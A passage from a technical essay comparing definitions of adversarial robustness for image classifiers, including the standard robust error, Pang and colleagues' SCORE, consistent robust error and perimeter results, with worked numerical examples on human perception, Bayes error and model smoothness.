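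Invalid images account for only part of the model's errors. Removing them raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated robust accuracy of people to 96.46%. By the team's criterion, 1,902 of the 2,629 images that fooled the model were still valid.

### When perturbations change what people see

The best evidence on human perception comes from larger photographs and larger changes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used neural networks to design perturbations and asked people what they saw. Small perturbations designed with ordinary networks had very little effect on people's answers. Perturbations of size 30, designed with networks trained to be robust at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0, led people to report a different category about 90% of the time. Presumably a perturbation can fool a robust network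 only by making the image resemble the new category, and people can see that resemblance too.

An $\ell_2$ change of 30 is much larger than the changes on the leaderboard, although it is well below the usual distance between two natural photographs. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, it shifts each colour value by about 20 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. ImageNet's standard budget of 4/255 allows an $\ell_2$ change of at most about 6 at that size. The experiment therefore shows that fairly small changes can alter what people see, but it does not show that changes within the standard budget often do.

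Other work on human perception addresses a different question or uses weaker evidence. Bartoldson and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which perturbations designed with ordinary networks fooled people, but only when they had little time to look. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered, with changes of 1/255 to 8/255. Someone can notice that a photograph looks strange without thinking it shows a different bird. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 ship that could pass for a car at first glance after an $\ell_2$ change of 1.12. This is the researchers' own impression, and the change is more than twice the usual budget of 0.5.

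*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) argues mathematically that human classification has limits too, because a small perturbation can leave a large share of recognisable images with no label. That would break the standard robust error's assumption that the true label stays the same near an image, although these images lose their label rather than get a new one.

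### How Bayes error limits robust accuracy

Uncertain labels also limit how accurate a robust classifier can be. Even a classifier that knows the true label distribution is wrong on some randomly drawn labels, as on the 60/40 cat image. The average of this unavoidable error over all inputs is the Bayes error:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_{p_d(x)}\left[1 - \max_y p_d(y|x)\right]$$

Zhang and Sun derive an upper limit on robust accuracy from the Bayes error, which they compute after blurring the data over the perturbation set. They blur the data because a robust classifier has to give an input's neighbours the same label as the input, and they prove that blurring never reduces the Bayes error.

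Changes in label probabilities between neighbouring inputs lower the limit on robust accuracy only if the inputs have different hard labels (most probable labels). For example, two equally likely inputs might each be in the other's perturbation set. If the probability of "cat" is 0.9 at one and 0.3 at the other, the best ordinary classifier answers "cat" at the first and "dog" at the second, and is right 80% of the time. A robust classifier has to give the same answer at both, and the better choice, "cat", is right only 60% of the time. If the probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.6, "cat" is the best answer at both inputs. Either classifier is then right 75% of the time, so requiring robustness doesn't reduce accuracy.

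Zhang and Sun's ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 applies to a budget of only 2/255. Models exceed that accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the smaller budget makes the conflict even harder to reconcile, because a model that is robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255.

The weak point is probably the estimate of the data distribution. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each known example and adds the bumps. On a two-dimensional artificial dataset with a known formula, they did not need this estimate, and their ceiling of 85.72% was just above the 84.24% a trained model achieved. With 3,072 dimensions and a few thousand images per class, the bumps may overlap where the real classes do not. They estimate the original Bayes error of CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images at 3.1% to 5.2%, so most of the error implied by the CIFAR-10 ceiling comes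 from the blurring.

The paper addresses a possible objection, that real classes are too far apart for this to matter, by citing CIFAR-10H, in which people gave mixed labels to more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. But the mixed labels show uncertainty about the photographs themselves, much of it slight, while the ceiling depends on how often the hard label changes nearby.

### What holds at ordinary budgets

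Most hard labels hold at the budgets people use, which supports the standard definition. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 93% of images keep a recognisable label by Bartoldson and colleagues' criterion, even though the attack targeted an unusually robust network. On MNIST, the automated attack changed the human label for only about a fifth of the digits, even with a far larger budget of 0.3. The exceptions matter most for models near the top of the leaderboard, whose scores differ by a few percentage points. They may also affect training, since Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that an ordinary training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog.

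The reply is weaker for label probabilities. None of these experiments had enough judgments per image to estimate a distribution before and after an attack. That would require about 50 judgments for each attacked image, the number Peterson and colleagues collected for each original. Pang and colleagues' objection to distributional invariance requires only that the label probabilities change, so it does not depend on the deceptive images. Its practical importance depends on how much the probabilities change. In the two-input example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the true distribution's standard robust error was 0.269, but with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.55 it would be only about 0.005.

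## Robustness as a prediction that follows the true label distribution

When label probabilities change within B(x), the standard robust error penalises a model for predicting the change. Pang and colleagues avoid this with their self-consistent robust error, SCORE. The attacker still picks the worst point x' in B(x), but the prediction at x' has to match the true label distribution at x' rather than the one at x.

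### One changed symbol

The standard robust error and SCORE differ in a single place:

$$R_{\text{Madry}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_d(x)}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_d(y|x) \,\|\, p_\theta(y|x')\right)\right]$$

$$R_{\text{SCORE}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_d(x)}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_d(y|x') \,\|\, p_\theta(y|x')\right)\right]$$

SCORE uses $p_d(y|x')$ as the target instead of $p_d(y|x)$, so the attacker looks for the point where the model is most wrong about the input it receives.

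A model that returns the true distribution at every x' has a KL divergence of zero at each of those points, so its SCORE is zero whatever B(x) contains. KL divergence is never negative, so no model can have a lower SCORE. Pang and colleagues call this property self-consistency, because the true distribution is optimal when measured against itself.

In the earlier example with two inputs, where the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 at a and 0.6 at b, the true distribution moves from last place to first:

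| Probability of "cat" at a and b | Standard robust error | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (true distribution) | 0.269 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.156 | 0.311 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.113 | 0.226 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.072 |

The model that answers 0.75 at both inputs has a SCORE of 0.072, because its answer is furthest from the truth at a, and the attacker can reach a from either input. A model that must give the same answer at both inputs can lower its SCORE slightly by answering 0.76, but not below about 0.064.

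### Equivariance without a group

Pang and colleagues use the term "local equivariance" for the behaviour that SCORE rewards, in which the prediction matches $p_d(y|x')$ separately at each point $x'$. Equivariance usually refers to a known group of transformations, such as rotations, and a fixed rule for how the output must respond to each one. SCORE involves no such group or rule, and only the data-generating process determines how much the prediction should change from one point to the next.

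Matching the true label distribution at each point is a stricter requirement than changing by the right amount between points. In the two-input example, a model that returns 0.85 at a and 0.55 at b changes by 0.3, as the true probability does, but its SCORE is still about 0.011 because both of its probabilities are slightly too low. If the true label distribution is constant within every B(x), SCORE equals the standard robust error for every model, so invariance is the correct form of local equivariance.

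If engineers know how a network's output should change when its input is rotated, they can build that rule into the network or test the network against it without labels. They can do neither with local equivariance, because nobody knows how the true label distribution changes between two nearly identical photographs.

### Experiments on a line

To compare what models learn under the two definitions, Pang and colleagues made up a problem with one real number as the input and two possible labels. The attacker could move the input by up to 1 in either direction. They drew 60,000 labelled examples from a known distribution and trained a small network with two hidden layers under each definition.

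The network trained on the standard robust error did not converge to the true label distribution. The network trained on SCORE came close, and the paper attributes the small remaining gap to the network's limited capacity. The definition of robust error can explain the difference between the two networks, but a shortage of data cannot, since 60,000 examples are plenty for a problem with one input number. However, the training program had direct access to $p_d(y|x)$, which is not available for real images, so the experiment tests the definition and not a usable training method.

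They then repeated the experiment with only six examples and added a network trained on the ordinary average KL divergence. They report that SCORE made better use of the examples because it trains the model on the worst point near each one while still targeting the true label distribution.

Another explanation is that SCORE received more information. Ordinary training uses the true distribution only at the six inputs, while SCORE can use it anywhere within a distance of 1 from each input, which covers up to 12 units of the line. A fairer comparison would also give ordinary training the true distribution at random points in those intervals. Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate the benefit of training on the worst case from the benefit of knowing the true distribution at more points.

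### The 0-1 form and the usual test

Let $\hat y(x')$ be the model's most probable label at x' and $y_d(x')$ the true hard label there. The 0-1 form of SCORE is the share of inputs for which the two differ somewhere in B(x):

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_d(x)}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}\left(\hat y(x') \neq y_d(x')\right)\right]$$

The 0-1 form of the standard robust error uses the hard label $y_d(x)$, while that of the equivariant error uses $y_d(x')$. Pang and colleagues argue that small perturbations change label probabilities but not the hard label. If so, the two forms are equal, the true distribution is optimal under both, and researchers can keep measuring robust accuracy as before.

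This is a reasonable approximation at the standard budget, where most CIFAR-10 images keep their hard label. But it also means that robust accuracy cannot directly measure what SCORE is meant to improve, so a high leaderboard rank is only indirect evidence that a model follows the true distribution.

The argument also conflicts with another advantage that Pang and colleagues claim for SCORE, that B(x) can be any set, such as one containing all inputs similar in meaning to x. The hard label will change within a large enough set, so the usual test will no longer agree with 0-1 SCORE. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* describes the extreme case, in which the attacker can reach every input. The best classifier is then a constant one if robustness means keeping the original label, but the correct one if robustness means giving the right answer at each altered input.

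### Older definitions with the same target

Researchers have no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk, as *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) points out, and some of them were judging altered inputs by their own correct answers before SCORE. In learning theory, each input usually has one correct label c(x), and a classifier h returns one label. The error-region risk of Diochnos and colleagues is

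$$\Pr_{x}\left[\exists x' \in B(x) : h(x') \neq c(x')\right]$$

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula under the name "exact-in-the-ball" risk. This risk is identical to 0-1 SCORE if c(x) is the true hard label. Diochnos and colleagues also remarked that their definitions extend to other loss functions. SCORE mainly adds a target that is a whole label distribution, so a model can be wrong about the probabilities even when its hard label is right.

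Parity functions are an even clearer case for this target than the earlier three-bit rule, under which a perfect classifier had a standard robust error of 50%. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that if the correct answer is whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd, flipping any one of those bits changes the answer, so a perfect classifier's standard robust error is 100%.

The definition is still demanding for any classifier that makes mistakes. Diochnos and colleagues prove a limit on robustness that applies to every classifier and classification task on strings of random bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings of 10,000 bits, an attacker who can flip about 117 bits can reach a mistake from half of all strings, and one who can flip about 234 can reach a mistake from 99% of them. The proof uses the fact that any set containing 1% of the strings has a great many strings close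 to it. They caution that the result does not cover realistic data such as images.

### Excluding perturbations that change the answer

A different solution keeps the original label as the target but forbids the attacker from making changes that would alter the right answer. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, define this restriction with a reference classifier, such as human vision. A perturbation is adversarial only if the reference gives the same answer before and after it, and the model agrees with the reference before it but not after. The adversarial risk is the share of inputs that have such a perturbation.

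They consider a model that minimises its ordinary error plus a multiple of this risk. They prove that if the reference always gives the true hard label, every minimiser with 0-1 loss is as accurate as any classifier can be. Accuracy and robustness then do not conflict, at least when the model can be any function and the training data is unlimited.

They prove the same for the standard definition if the hard label never changes within the attacker's budget, which the usual test assumes. Without this assumption, a large enough weight on robustness reduces accuracy. They illustrate this with points from two squares in the plane. Each square has a different majority label, with a probability of 70%, so no classifier can have an error below 30%. The best boundary runs midway between the squares, at a distance of 1 from both. Linear classifiers trained for robustness kept the minimum error of 30%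 for budgets up to 1, but could have a higher error for larger budgets.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, restrict the attacker further. They consider two labels, +1 and −1, and a true score $g_\star(x)$ that determines the probability of +1. Their consistent robust error is

$$E_{\text{rob}}^{\text{cns}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|_q \le \epsilon \\ g_\star(x+\delta) = g_\star(x)}} \mathbf{1}\left\{y \neq \hat y(x+\delta)\right\}\right]$$

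The attacker may use only perturbations δ that leave the true score unchanged. Equal scores imply equal label distributions, so distributional invariance always holds for these perturbations, though it may fail in an ordinary perturbation set. The restriction also excludes perturbations that keep the hard label but change its probability, for example from 0.9 to 0.6. The consistent robust error is therefore a lower bound on the error from attacks that preserve the hard label, and the standard robust error is an upper bound.

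For linear classifiers, a short formula shows when such an attack exists. Suppose the true score is $w_\star \cdot x$ and the model predicts the sign of $\hat w \cdot x$. The true score stays the same only if δ is perpendicular to $w_\star$. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker's best choice is to move along $\hat w_\perp$, the part of $\hat w$ that is perpendicular to $w_\star$. This changes the model's score by $\epsilon\|\hat w_\perp\|_2$, so a consistent attack exists if and only if

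$$\epsilon \, \|\hat w_\perp\|_2 \ge |\hat w \cdot x|$$

An unrestricted attacker succeeds when its budget $\epsilon$ satisfies $\epsilon \, \|\hat w\|_2 \ge |\hat w \cdot x|$. For example, let $w_\star$ point along the first axis, let $\hat w$ be (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and let the model's score $\hat w \cdot x$ be 0.5. An unrestricted attacker then needs a budget of 0.5. A consistent attacker can use only the second component of $\hat w$, 0.6, so it needs 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. If $\hat w$ pointed along $w_\star$, no consistent attack would exist at any budget.

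Training on finite data rarely achieves perfect alignment. Under the assumptions of Vilucchio and colleagues, even the best possible estimate of $w_\star$ is slightly off, so some consistent attacks always remain. In their calculations, more training data reduced the consistent robust error faster than the standard one.

### A model that misses a real change

These definitions disagree most about a model that keeps its answer when the correct answer changes. Suppose a certainly shows a cat, b certainly shows a dog, the two are equally likely, and each lies in the other's perturbation set. The table compares a perfect classifier with one that always answers "cat".

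| Definition | Target for the prediction at x' | Permitted perturbations | Error of the perfect classifier | Error of always answering "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robust error, 0-1 form | Label at x | All of B(x) | 100% | 50% |
| 0-1 SCORE, error-region risk, exact-in-the-ball risk | Label at x' | All of B(x) | 0% | 100% |
| Adversarial risk of Suggala and colleagues | Label at x, if the model was right at x | Those that keep the reference's label | 0% | 0%, plus an ordinary error of 50% |
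| Consistent robust error of Vilucchio and colleagues | Label at x | Those that keep the true score | 0% | 50% |

SCORE penalises the always-"cat" classifier even when the original image is a, because the attacker can change the cat in a into the dog in b and the classifier will still output "cat". This is an invariance-based adversarial example. If the attacker cannot make label-changing perturbations, the classifier's mistake counts only when b occurs naturally. If b never does, the classifier has no error under either of the restricted definitions, but its 0-1 SCORE is still 100%, provided that b has a true label.

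### Images that no camera produces

That proviso is a serious difficulty for SCORE. The label distribution at an input is the probability of the input and each label occurring together, divided by the total probability of the input. If the data-generating process never produces x', this is zero divided by zero. Two versions of $p_d(y|x')$ can then match on every image that occurs but differ on an adversarial image. They are equally valid, but the same model may have a different SCORE under each. Pang and colleagues do not discuss this case.

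One possible answer is that camera noise gives every image some tiny probability, so the label distribution is defined everywhere, but it may be strange. Suppose a measurement is 0 for cats and 1 for dogs, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that cats and dogs are equally common. A value of 0.6 is six standard deviations from the average cat and four from the average dog, so hardly any animal produces it. Yet under these assumptions, an animal with that value is about 22,000 times as likely to be a dog as a cat. A cautious prediction of 60% dog would have a KL divergence of 0.51 there, even though almost no data fall near that value.

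Another answer is to treat human judgment as the truth, as Suggala and colleagues suggest for image recognition. People can judge any image, including one that would not occur as a natural photograph. But the target is then human perception, which may differ from the label distribution in the data.

Even if every input has a correct label, the training data may not determine it. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this with strings whose first two bits are always equal. The correct label is either always the first bit or always the second, and the learner cannot tell which from any number of examples, because the two rules agree on every string in the data. An attacker can make the rules disagree by flipping one of the two bits. Whichever classifier the learner chooses, its exact-in-the-ball risk, averaged over the two possible rules, is at least 50%. Ordinary learning is easy here, since either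 rule is always right on unaltered strings. To find out which rule is correct, the learner would need correct labels for altered strings.

The standard robust error avoids the problem by giving the altered image the original's label distribution. This convention may be wrong, but it always provides a target.

### What SCORE adds to ordinary training

The true label distribution minimises both SCORE and the ordinary average KL divergence. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ordinary training should therefore find the same solution without searching for worst-case points. If so, SCORE can only be useful when data are limited.

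Pang and colleagues argue that preparing for the worst point near each example is useful because it extracts more information from a small sample, and they cite the experiment with six examples. They concede that a shortage of data can still cause a trade-off between robustness and accuracy under SCORE, but they expect the model to approach the true distribution as data accumulate.

The six-example experiment is weak support, because SCORE was given more correct answers. Suggala and colleagues make a better argument, though for their own definition. They describe a task where a few features determine the label and many others are noise. A classifier can give each noise feature a tiny weight and remain almost as accurate as the best one, because the random contributions largely cancel. But an attacker can push all the noise features in the same harmful direction, so their contributions add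 up.

Suppose the useful features contribute 9 on average to the score for the correct label, with a standard deviation of 3. There are also 10,000 useless features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Together they add noise with a standard deviation of 1, which raises the error from about 0.13% to 0.22%. But if an attacker shifts every useless feature by 0.18 in the harmful direction, the average score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.18 = 18, from 9 to −9, and nearly every prediction is wrong. Ordinary training on a limited sample could easily miss an extra error of 0.09 percentage points. The worst-case search in SCORE would find the flaw at once, because shifting the useless features changes the prediction but not the true label.

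Suggala and colleagues also describe a case in which unlimited data would not make the classifier robust. The useless features are always zero in the data, so gradient descent leaves their weights at their random starting values. The trained classifier is as accurate as possible on unaltered inputs, yet an attacker who changes the useless features can reverse at least 95% of its predictions.

SCORE and ordinary training therefore share an optimum only on the inputs that the data cover. To correct the weights of the useless features, SCORE would need the true label distribution at inputs where those features are not zero, and the data contain no such inputs. Suggala and colleagues supply this distribution by assuming a reference classifier that ignores the useless features. For real photographs, someone would have to justify a similar assumption about images that no camera has taken.

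## How each definition shapes a model's smoothness

An attacker can exploit a prediction that changes sharply between neighbouring inputs, so both definitions of robustness limit how fast predictions vary. Under invariance, the ideal prediction is constant within B(x), while under local equivariance it changes exactly as fast as the true label distribution. A model whose predictions vary less than the true distribution is over-smoothed.

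### Four measures of smoothness

The input gradient $\nabla_x p_\theta(y|x)$ gives the rate at which the probability of label y changes at a single point x as each number in the input changes, and its norm combines these rates into one number. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in the region B(x). Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes, so a straight slope has no curvature, however steep it is.

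None of these measures suits a classifier that returns only a hard label, because its output is constant except where it jumps. For such classifiers, mathematicians measure the length of the decision boundary, the line or surface that separates the labels.

The logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$ shows how the measures differ. Its slope is greatest at x = 0, where it is 0.25, so its Lipschitz constant on any interval around 0 is also 0.25. Its curvature is zero at x = 0 and peaks near x = ±1.3. The decision boundary is the point x = 0, and it stays there if the curve is made ten times as steep, which raises the slope at that point to 2.5.

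### What each error penalises

For small budgets, the two robust errors separate into an ordinary error and a smoothness penalty. The separation is simplest with the $\ell_1$ distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Pang and colleagues derive it for SCORE, assuming that the model gives the true hard label c too little probability and every other label too much. The total excess on the other labels then equals the shortfall on c, so

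$$\|p_d(\cdot|x)-p_\theta(\cdot|x)\|_1 = 2\left(p_d(c|x)-p_\theta(c|x)\right)$$

Now let the attacker add a small change δ to x. Under the standard robust error, the target stays at $p_d(c|x)$, and only the prediction moves. To first order, the distance grows by $-2\nabla_x p_\theta(c|x)\cdot\delta$. The largest value this can take within the budget is $2\epsilon\|\nabla_x p_\theta(c|x)\|_q$. The number q depends on the attacker's norm: an $\ell_2$ budget gives the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget gives the sum of its absolute values. Averaged over inputs,

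$$R^{\ell_1}_{\text{Madry}} = R^{\ell_1}_{\text{Standard}} + 2\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_x p_\theta(c|x)\|_q\right] + o(\epsilon)$$

where o(ε) stands for terms that shrink faster than ε. Under SCORE, the target moves as well, so its gradient enters the penalty:

$$R^{\ell_1}_{\text{SCORE}} = R^{\ell_1}_{\text{Standard}} + 2\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_x p_d(c|x)-\nabla_x p_\theta(c|x)\|_q\right] + o(\epsilon)$$

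Invariance penalises any slope in the model, while equivariance penalises only a slope that differs from that of the true function. Equivariance therefore penalises a model that is too flat as well as one that is too steep.

With two labels, the formulas hold without the sign assumption, because the differences between the true and predicted probabilities always have equal size and opposite signs. With more labels, the assumption can fail. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the model returns 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35, it underestimates two labels at once.

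The restriction to small ε is more serious. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a perturbation can change all of them at once by up to 8/255 each. If the probability had a derivative of only 0.01 with respect to each value, the linear formula would predict a change in probability of 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. The gradient at x may then poorly predict how the model behaves elsewhere in B(x), so the expansions show the direction of the pressure more reliably than its size.

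### A logistic curve under both definitions

Suppose the input x is a single number and the true probability of label 1 is the logistic curve. We compare models of the form $1/(1+e^{-wx})$, where w sets the steepness and w = 1 gives the true curve. At x = 0 every such model predicts 0.5, so the ordinary error there is zero and only the penalties differ. With ε = 0.1, the invariance penalty is 0.05 for the true curve, 0.025 for w = 0.5 and zero for a flat line. The equivariance penalty is zero for the true curve, 0.025 for w = 0.5 and 0.05 for a flat line.

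These penalties do not determine the best curve over all inputs. The $\ell_1$ error grows in proportion to any departure from the truth, so a small penalty may not be enough to shift the optimum. With cross-entropy on sampled labels, which is closer to what people train on, the penalty does shift the optimum, and in this example the best curve has an exact formula.

Let the inputs be spread evenly over a line much longer than ε, and draw each label from the true distribution p. The attacker in the original formula of Mądry and colleagues knows the label. Against a rising curve, it moves every label-1 example left by ε and every label-0 example right by ε. The examples that arrive at a point u are then label-1 examples from u + ε and label-0 examples from u − ε. The best prediction at u is the share with label 1:

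$$q(u) = \frac{p(u+\epsilon)}{p(u+\epsilon)+1-p(u-\epsilon)}$$

For the logistic curve, q rises with u, so these moves are the attacker's best. No other model can do better, because the attacker could make the same moves against it, and q has the lowest possible loss on the resulting examples.

| Input | True probability, and the best model under SCORE | Best model under invariance, ε = 0.25 | Best model under invariance, ε = 1 |
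|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.638 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.859 | 0.780 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.941 | 0.892 |
| Slope at 0 | 0.250 | 0.219 | 0.134 |

Defining robustness by invariance flattens the model's probability curve, and a larger perturbation budget flattens it more. SCORE, which uses equivariance, leaves the slope at 0.25 for any budget. The flattening makes the predicted probabilities less accurate, but the hard label stays correct everywhere.

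The result depends on whether the attacker knows the label. In the KL form, where the attacker does not, the flattened curve for ε = 1 is worse on average than the true curve. At x = 2, for example, its worst KL divergence is 0.152, compared with 0.067 for the true curve. The best amount of smoothing can therefore differ between the two forms.

### One-hot labels remove the difference

If an image's stored label is the target throughout B(x), the target's gradient is zero. The equivariance penalty $\|\nabla_x p_d - \nabla_x p_\theta\|_q$ then becomes $\|\nabla_x p_\theta\|_q$, which is the invariance penalty.

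Pang and colleagues point out that one-hot labels make their sign assumption trivially true, since the stored label has probability 1 and the others 0. But using these labels also removes the term that distinguishes SCORE from the standard error. Training a model to have the true slope requires information about that slope from a source other than the stored labels of individual images.

### The boundary of a hard classifier

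For classifiers that return one of two hard labels, an exact result takes the place of the gradient expansion. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, describe a classifier by the set A of inputs that it labels 1. An input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as an error with or without an attack. An input that it gets right becomes an error exactly when the other side of the boundary is less than ε away. The standard robust error with 0-1 loss is therefore

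$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)}\mathbf{1}(\hat y(x')\neq y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(\hat y(x)\neq y)\right] + \epsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon(A)$$

with

$$\epsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon(A) = \Pr(y=0,\ x\notin A,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A)<\epsilon) + \Pr(y=1,\ x\in A,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A^c)<\epsilon)$$

Here $A^c$ is the set of inputs labelled 0. $\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon$ is a perimeter because, for small ε and well-behaved data, it behaves like the length of the boundary weighted by how much data lies near it. Bungert and colleagues call it nonlocal because it measures a strip of finite width instead of the boundary line. The identity holds for any ε and any distance function if B(x) excludes points exactly ε from x.

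Because of the perimeter term, misclassifying a small region can lower the standard robust error. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a square of area 1, the label is 1 inside a circle of radius 0.03 and 0 everywhere else, and ε is 0.02. A perfect classifier has no ordinary error, but an attacker can fool it on every input between 0.01 and 0.05 from the circle's centre, which is 0.75% of the data. A classifier that always answers 0 is wrong only inside the circle, on 0.28% of the data, and an attacker can't change its answer. Its standard robust error is therefore lower, although the labels inside the circle are certain. Under 0-1 SCORE, the perfect classifier has no error and the constant one has an error of 0.79%, because an attacker can move nearby inputs into the circle, where its answer is wrong.

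The same penalty is useful when many boundaries give the lowest ordinary error. This happens where both labels are equally likely or where there are no data, and some of these boundaries pass needlessly close to the data. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that, under certain conditions, adversarial training selects the one with the smallest perimeter as ε shrinks to zero. Bungert and colleagues also prove that with Euclidean distance, at least one optimal robust classifier has a boundary without corners, even if the best ordinary classifier's boundary is irregular.

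Their result extends to models that return a number between 0 and 1. The perimeter then becomes a total variation, which measures how far the output can rise near label-0 inputs and fall near label-1 inputs. Thresholding the best such model gives an optimal hard classifier, so using soft outputs does not remove the pressure towards a short boundary in this setting.

### Training with Gaussian noise

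Some methods add random noise to the training images instead of searching for the worst change. One of them, randomized smoothing, also averages the model's predictions over noisy copies of each test image. Pang and colleagues analyse the training step. Let $R_G(v)$ be the cross-entropy after adding Gaussian noise of variance v to each input, and let $p_d^v(x|y)$ be the distribution of noisy images with label y. They prove that

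$$\frac{d}{dv}R_G(v) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y|x)\cdot\nabla_x\log p_d^v(x|y)\right]$$

The proof treats the noise as diffusion. As v grows, the images of each class spread out like heat, at a rate given by the second derivatives of their density. Integration by parts then moves one derivative from the density to the model.

For small v, the noisy loss is the clean loss plus v times this expression. Training to lower this loss pushes the model's gradient towards the direction opposite to the score, $\nabla_x \log p_d(x|y)$, which points towards images more typical of label y. Pang and colleagues see this as evidence that robust training has something in common with learning to generate images. They add that the alignment can never be perfect, because the model's probabilities sum to 1 and so their gradients must sum to zero.

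Moving the other derivative across gives a more direct interpretation. The expression equals minus half the average sum of second derivatives of $\log p_\theta(y|x)$, which is a measure of curvature. If the model matches the true distribution at v = 0, this comes to

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y|x)\|_2^2\right]$$

Noise training therefore penalises steep predictions too. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) cites an earlier result that training with unlimited noise samples is equivalent to penalising the gradient norm.

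With unlimited data, the best model under noise training predicts the true label distribution of the noisy images. On the logistic curve with evenly spread inputs, noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduces the central slope from 0.25 to about 0.21, while the worst-case attacker with a budget of 1 reduces it to 0.134. Random noise flattens the curve less because it moves inputs in helpful directions as often as in harmful ones.

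### How smooth trained networks are

The claim that real networks are over-smoothed has less support from evidence than from theory. Pang and colleagues cite two earlier papers for it and measure over-smoothing only in their one-dimensional examples. One of those papers, *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), proposes a different target, which changes gradually from the stored label at the original image to equal probabilities for all labels at the edge of the perturbation set. The model can then reject attacked images because its confidence in them is low. However, the researchers chose the rate of change, so the target need not match the true label distribution.

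Srinivas and colleagues measured the smoothness of ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They distinguished on-manifold changes to an image, which resemble the differences between natural images, from off-manifold changes, which lead away from natural images. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and used it to estimate the directions in which natural images vary. They then added random noise of a fixed size in the on-manifold and off-manifold directions separately and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed.

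Srinivas and colleagues found that networks with little or no robustness training reacted more to off-manifold noise. As the weight on robustness increased, the reaction to off-manifold noise fell steadily while the reaction to on-manifold noise stayed about the same. Beyond some point, the on-manifold reaction also fell, and clean accuracy dropped steeply. They call these three stages weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. The pattern was similar for the training methods they compared, including gradient penalties and randomized smoothing.

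The last stage looks like over-smoothing, since the networks stopped responding to differences that matter for the label. The paper suggests the principle that a model should not be more robust than the best possible classifier, which is close to the argument for local equivariance. But the experiment did not estimate label distributions, so it cannot show exactly where over-smoothing began. It also used random noise, which is weak evidence about the worst point in B(x). And because the networks became excessively robust only at high settings, the results do not show that models trained at the usual budgets are over-smoothed.

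### Where flatness costs little

The three stages follow from how a gradient penalty combines with the ordinary loss. On-manifold and off-manifold directions are perpendicular, so the squared gradient splits into two parts:

$$\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2 = \|\nabla_x^{\text{on}} f(x)\|^2 + \|\nabla_x^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2$$

To fit the training data, a network needs some slope in the on-manifold directions, because labels change along them. Reducing that slope eventually raises the training loss. Fitting the data doesn't require a slope in the off-manifold directions, so the network can reduce it with little effect on the loss. Srinivas and colleagues present this as an argument and not a proof, since a real network may be unable to change one slope without affecting the other.

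For linear models, the argument holds exactly. A small penalty on the weights removes any component that the training data do not support. It would protect the classifier from Suggala and colleagues in which the useless features are always zero in the data, by shrinking those features' weights to zero without changing any prediction on natural inputs.

Invariance is a helpful assumption in directions where the label does not change, and SCORE would favour the same flatness there if it were given the true distribution. The definitions conflict in directions where both natural images and their label probabilities vary.

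### Gradients that resemble the object

Unexpectedly, the input gradients of robust networks are often recognisable to people. Pang and colleagues marked the 10% of pixel positions with the largest derivatives in a ResNet-50 network adversarially trained on ImageNet, and the marks followed the shapes of objects. They report that in an ordinary network such marks are noisy and scattered almost evenly over the picture.

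They explain this with the expansion of SCORE. If adversarial training also lowers SCORE, it should bring the model's gradient closer to the gradient of the true distribution, which presumably follows the features that determine the label. In their one-dimensional example, the gap between the two gradients did shrink early in training. However, that example used the true label distribution. With one-hot labels, the penalty only shrinks the model's gradient, and the formula has no term that moves it towards the true one.

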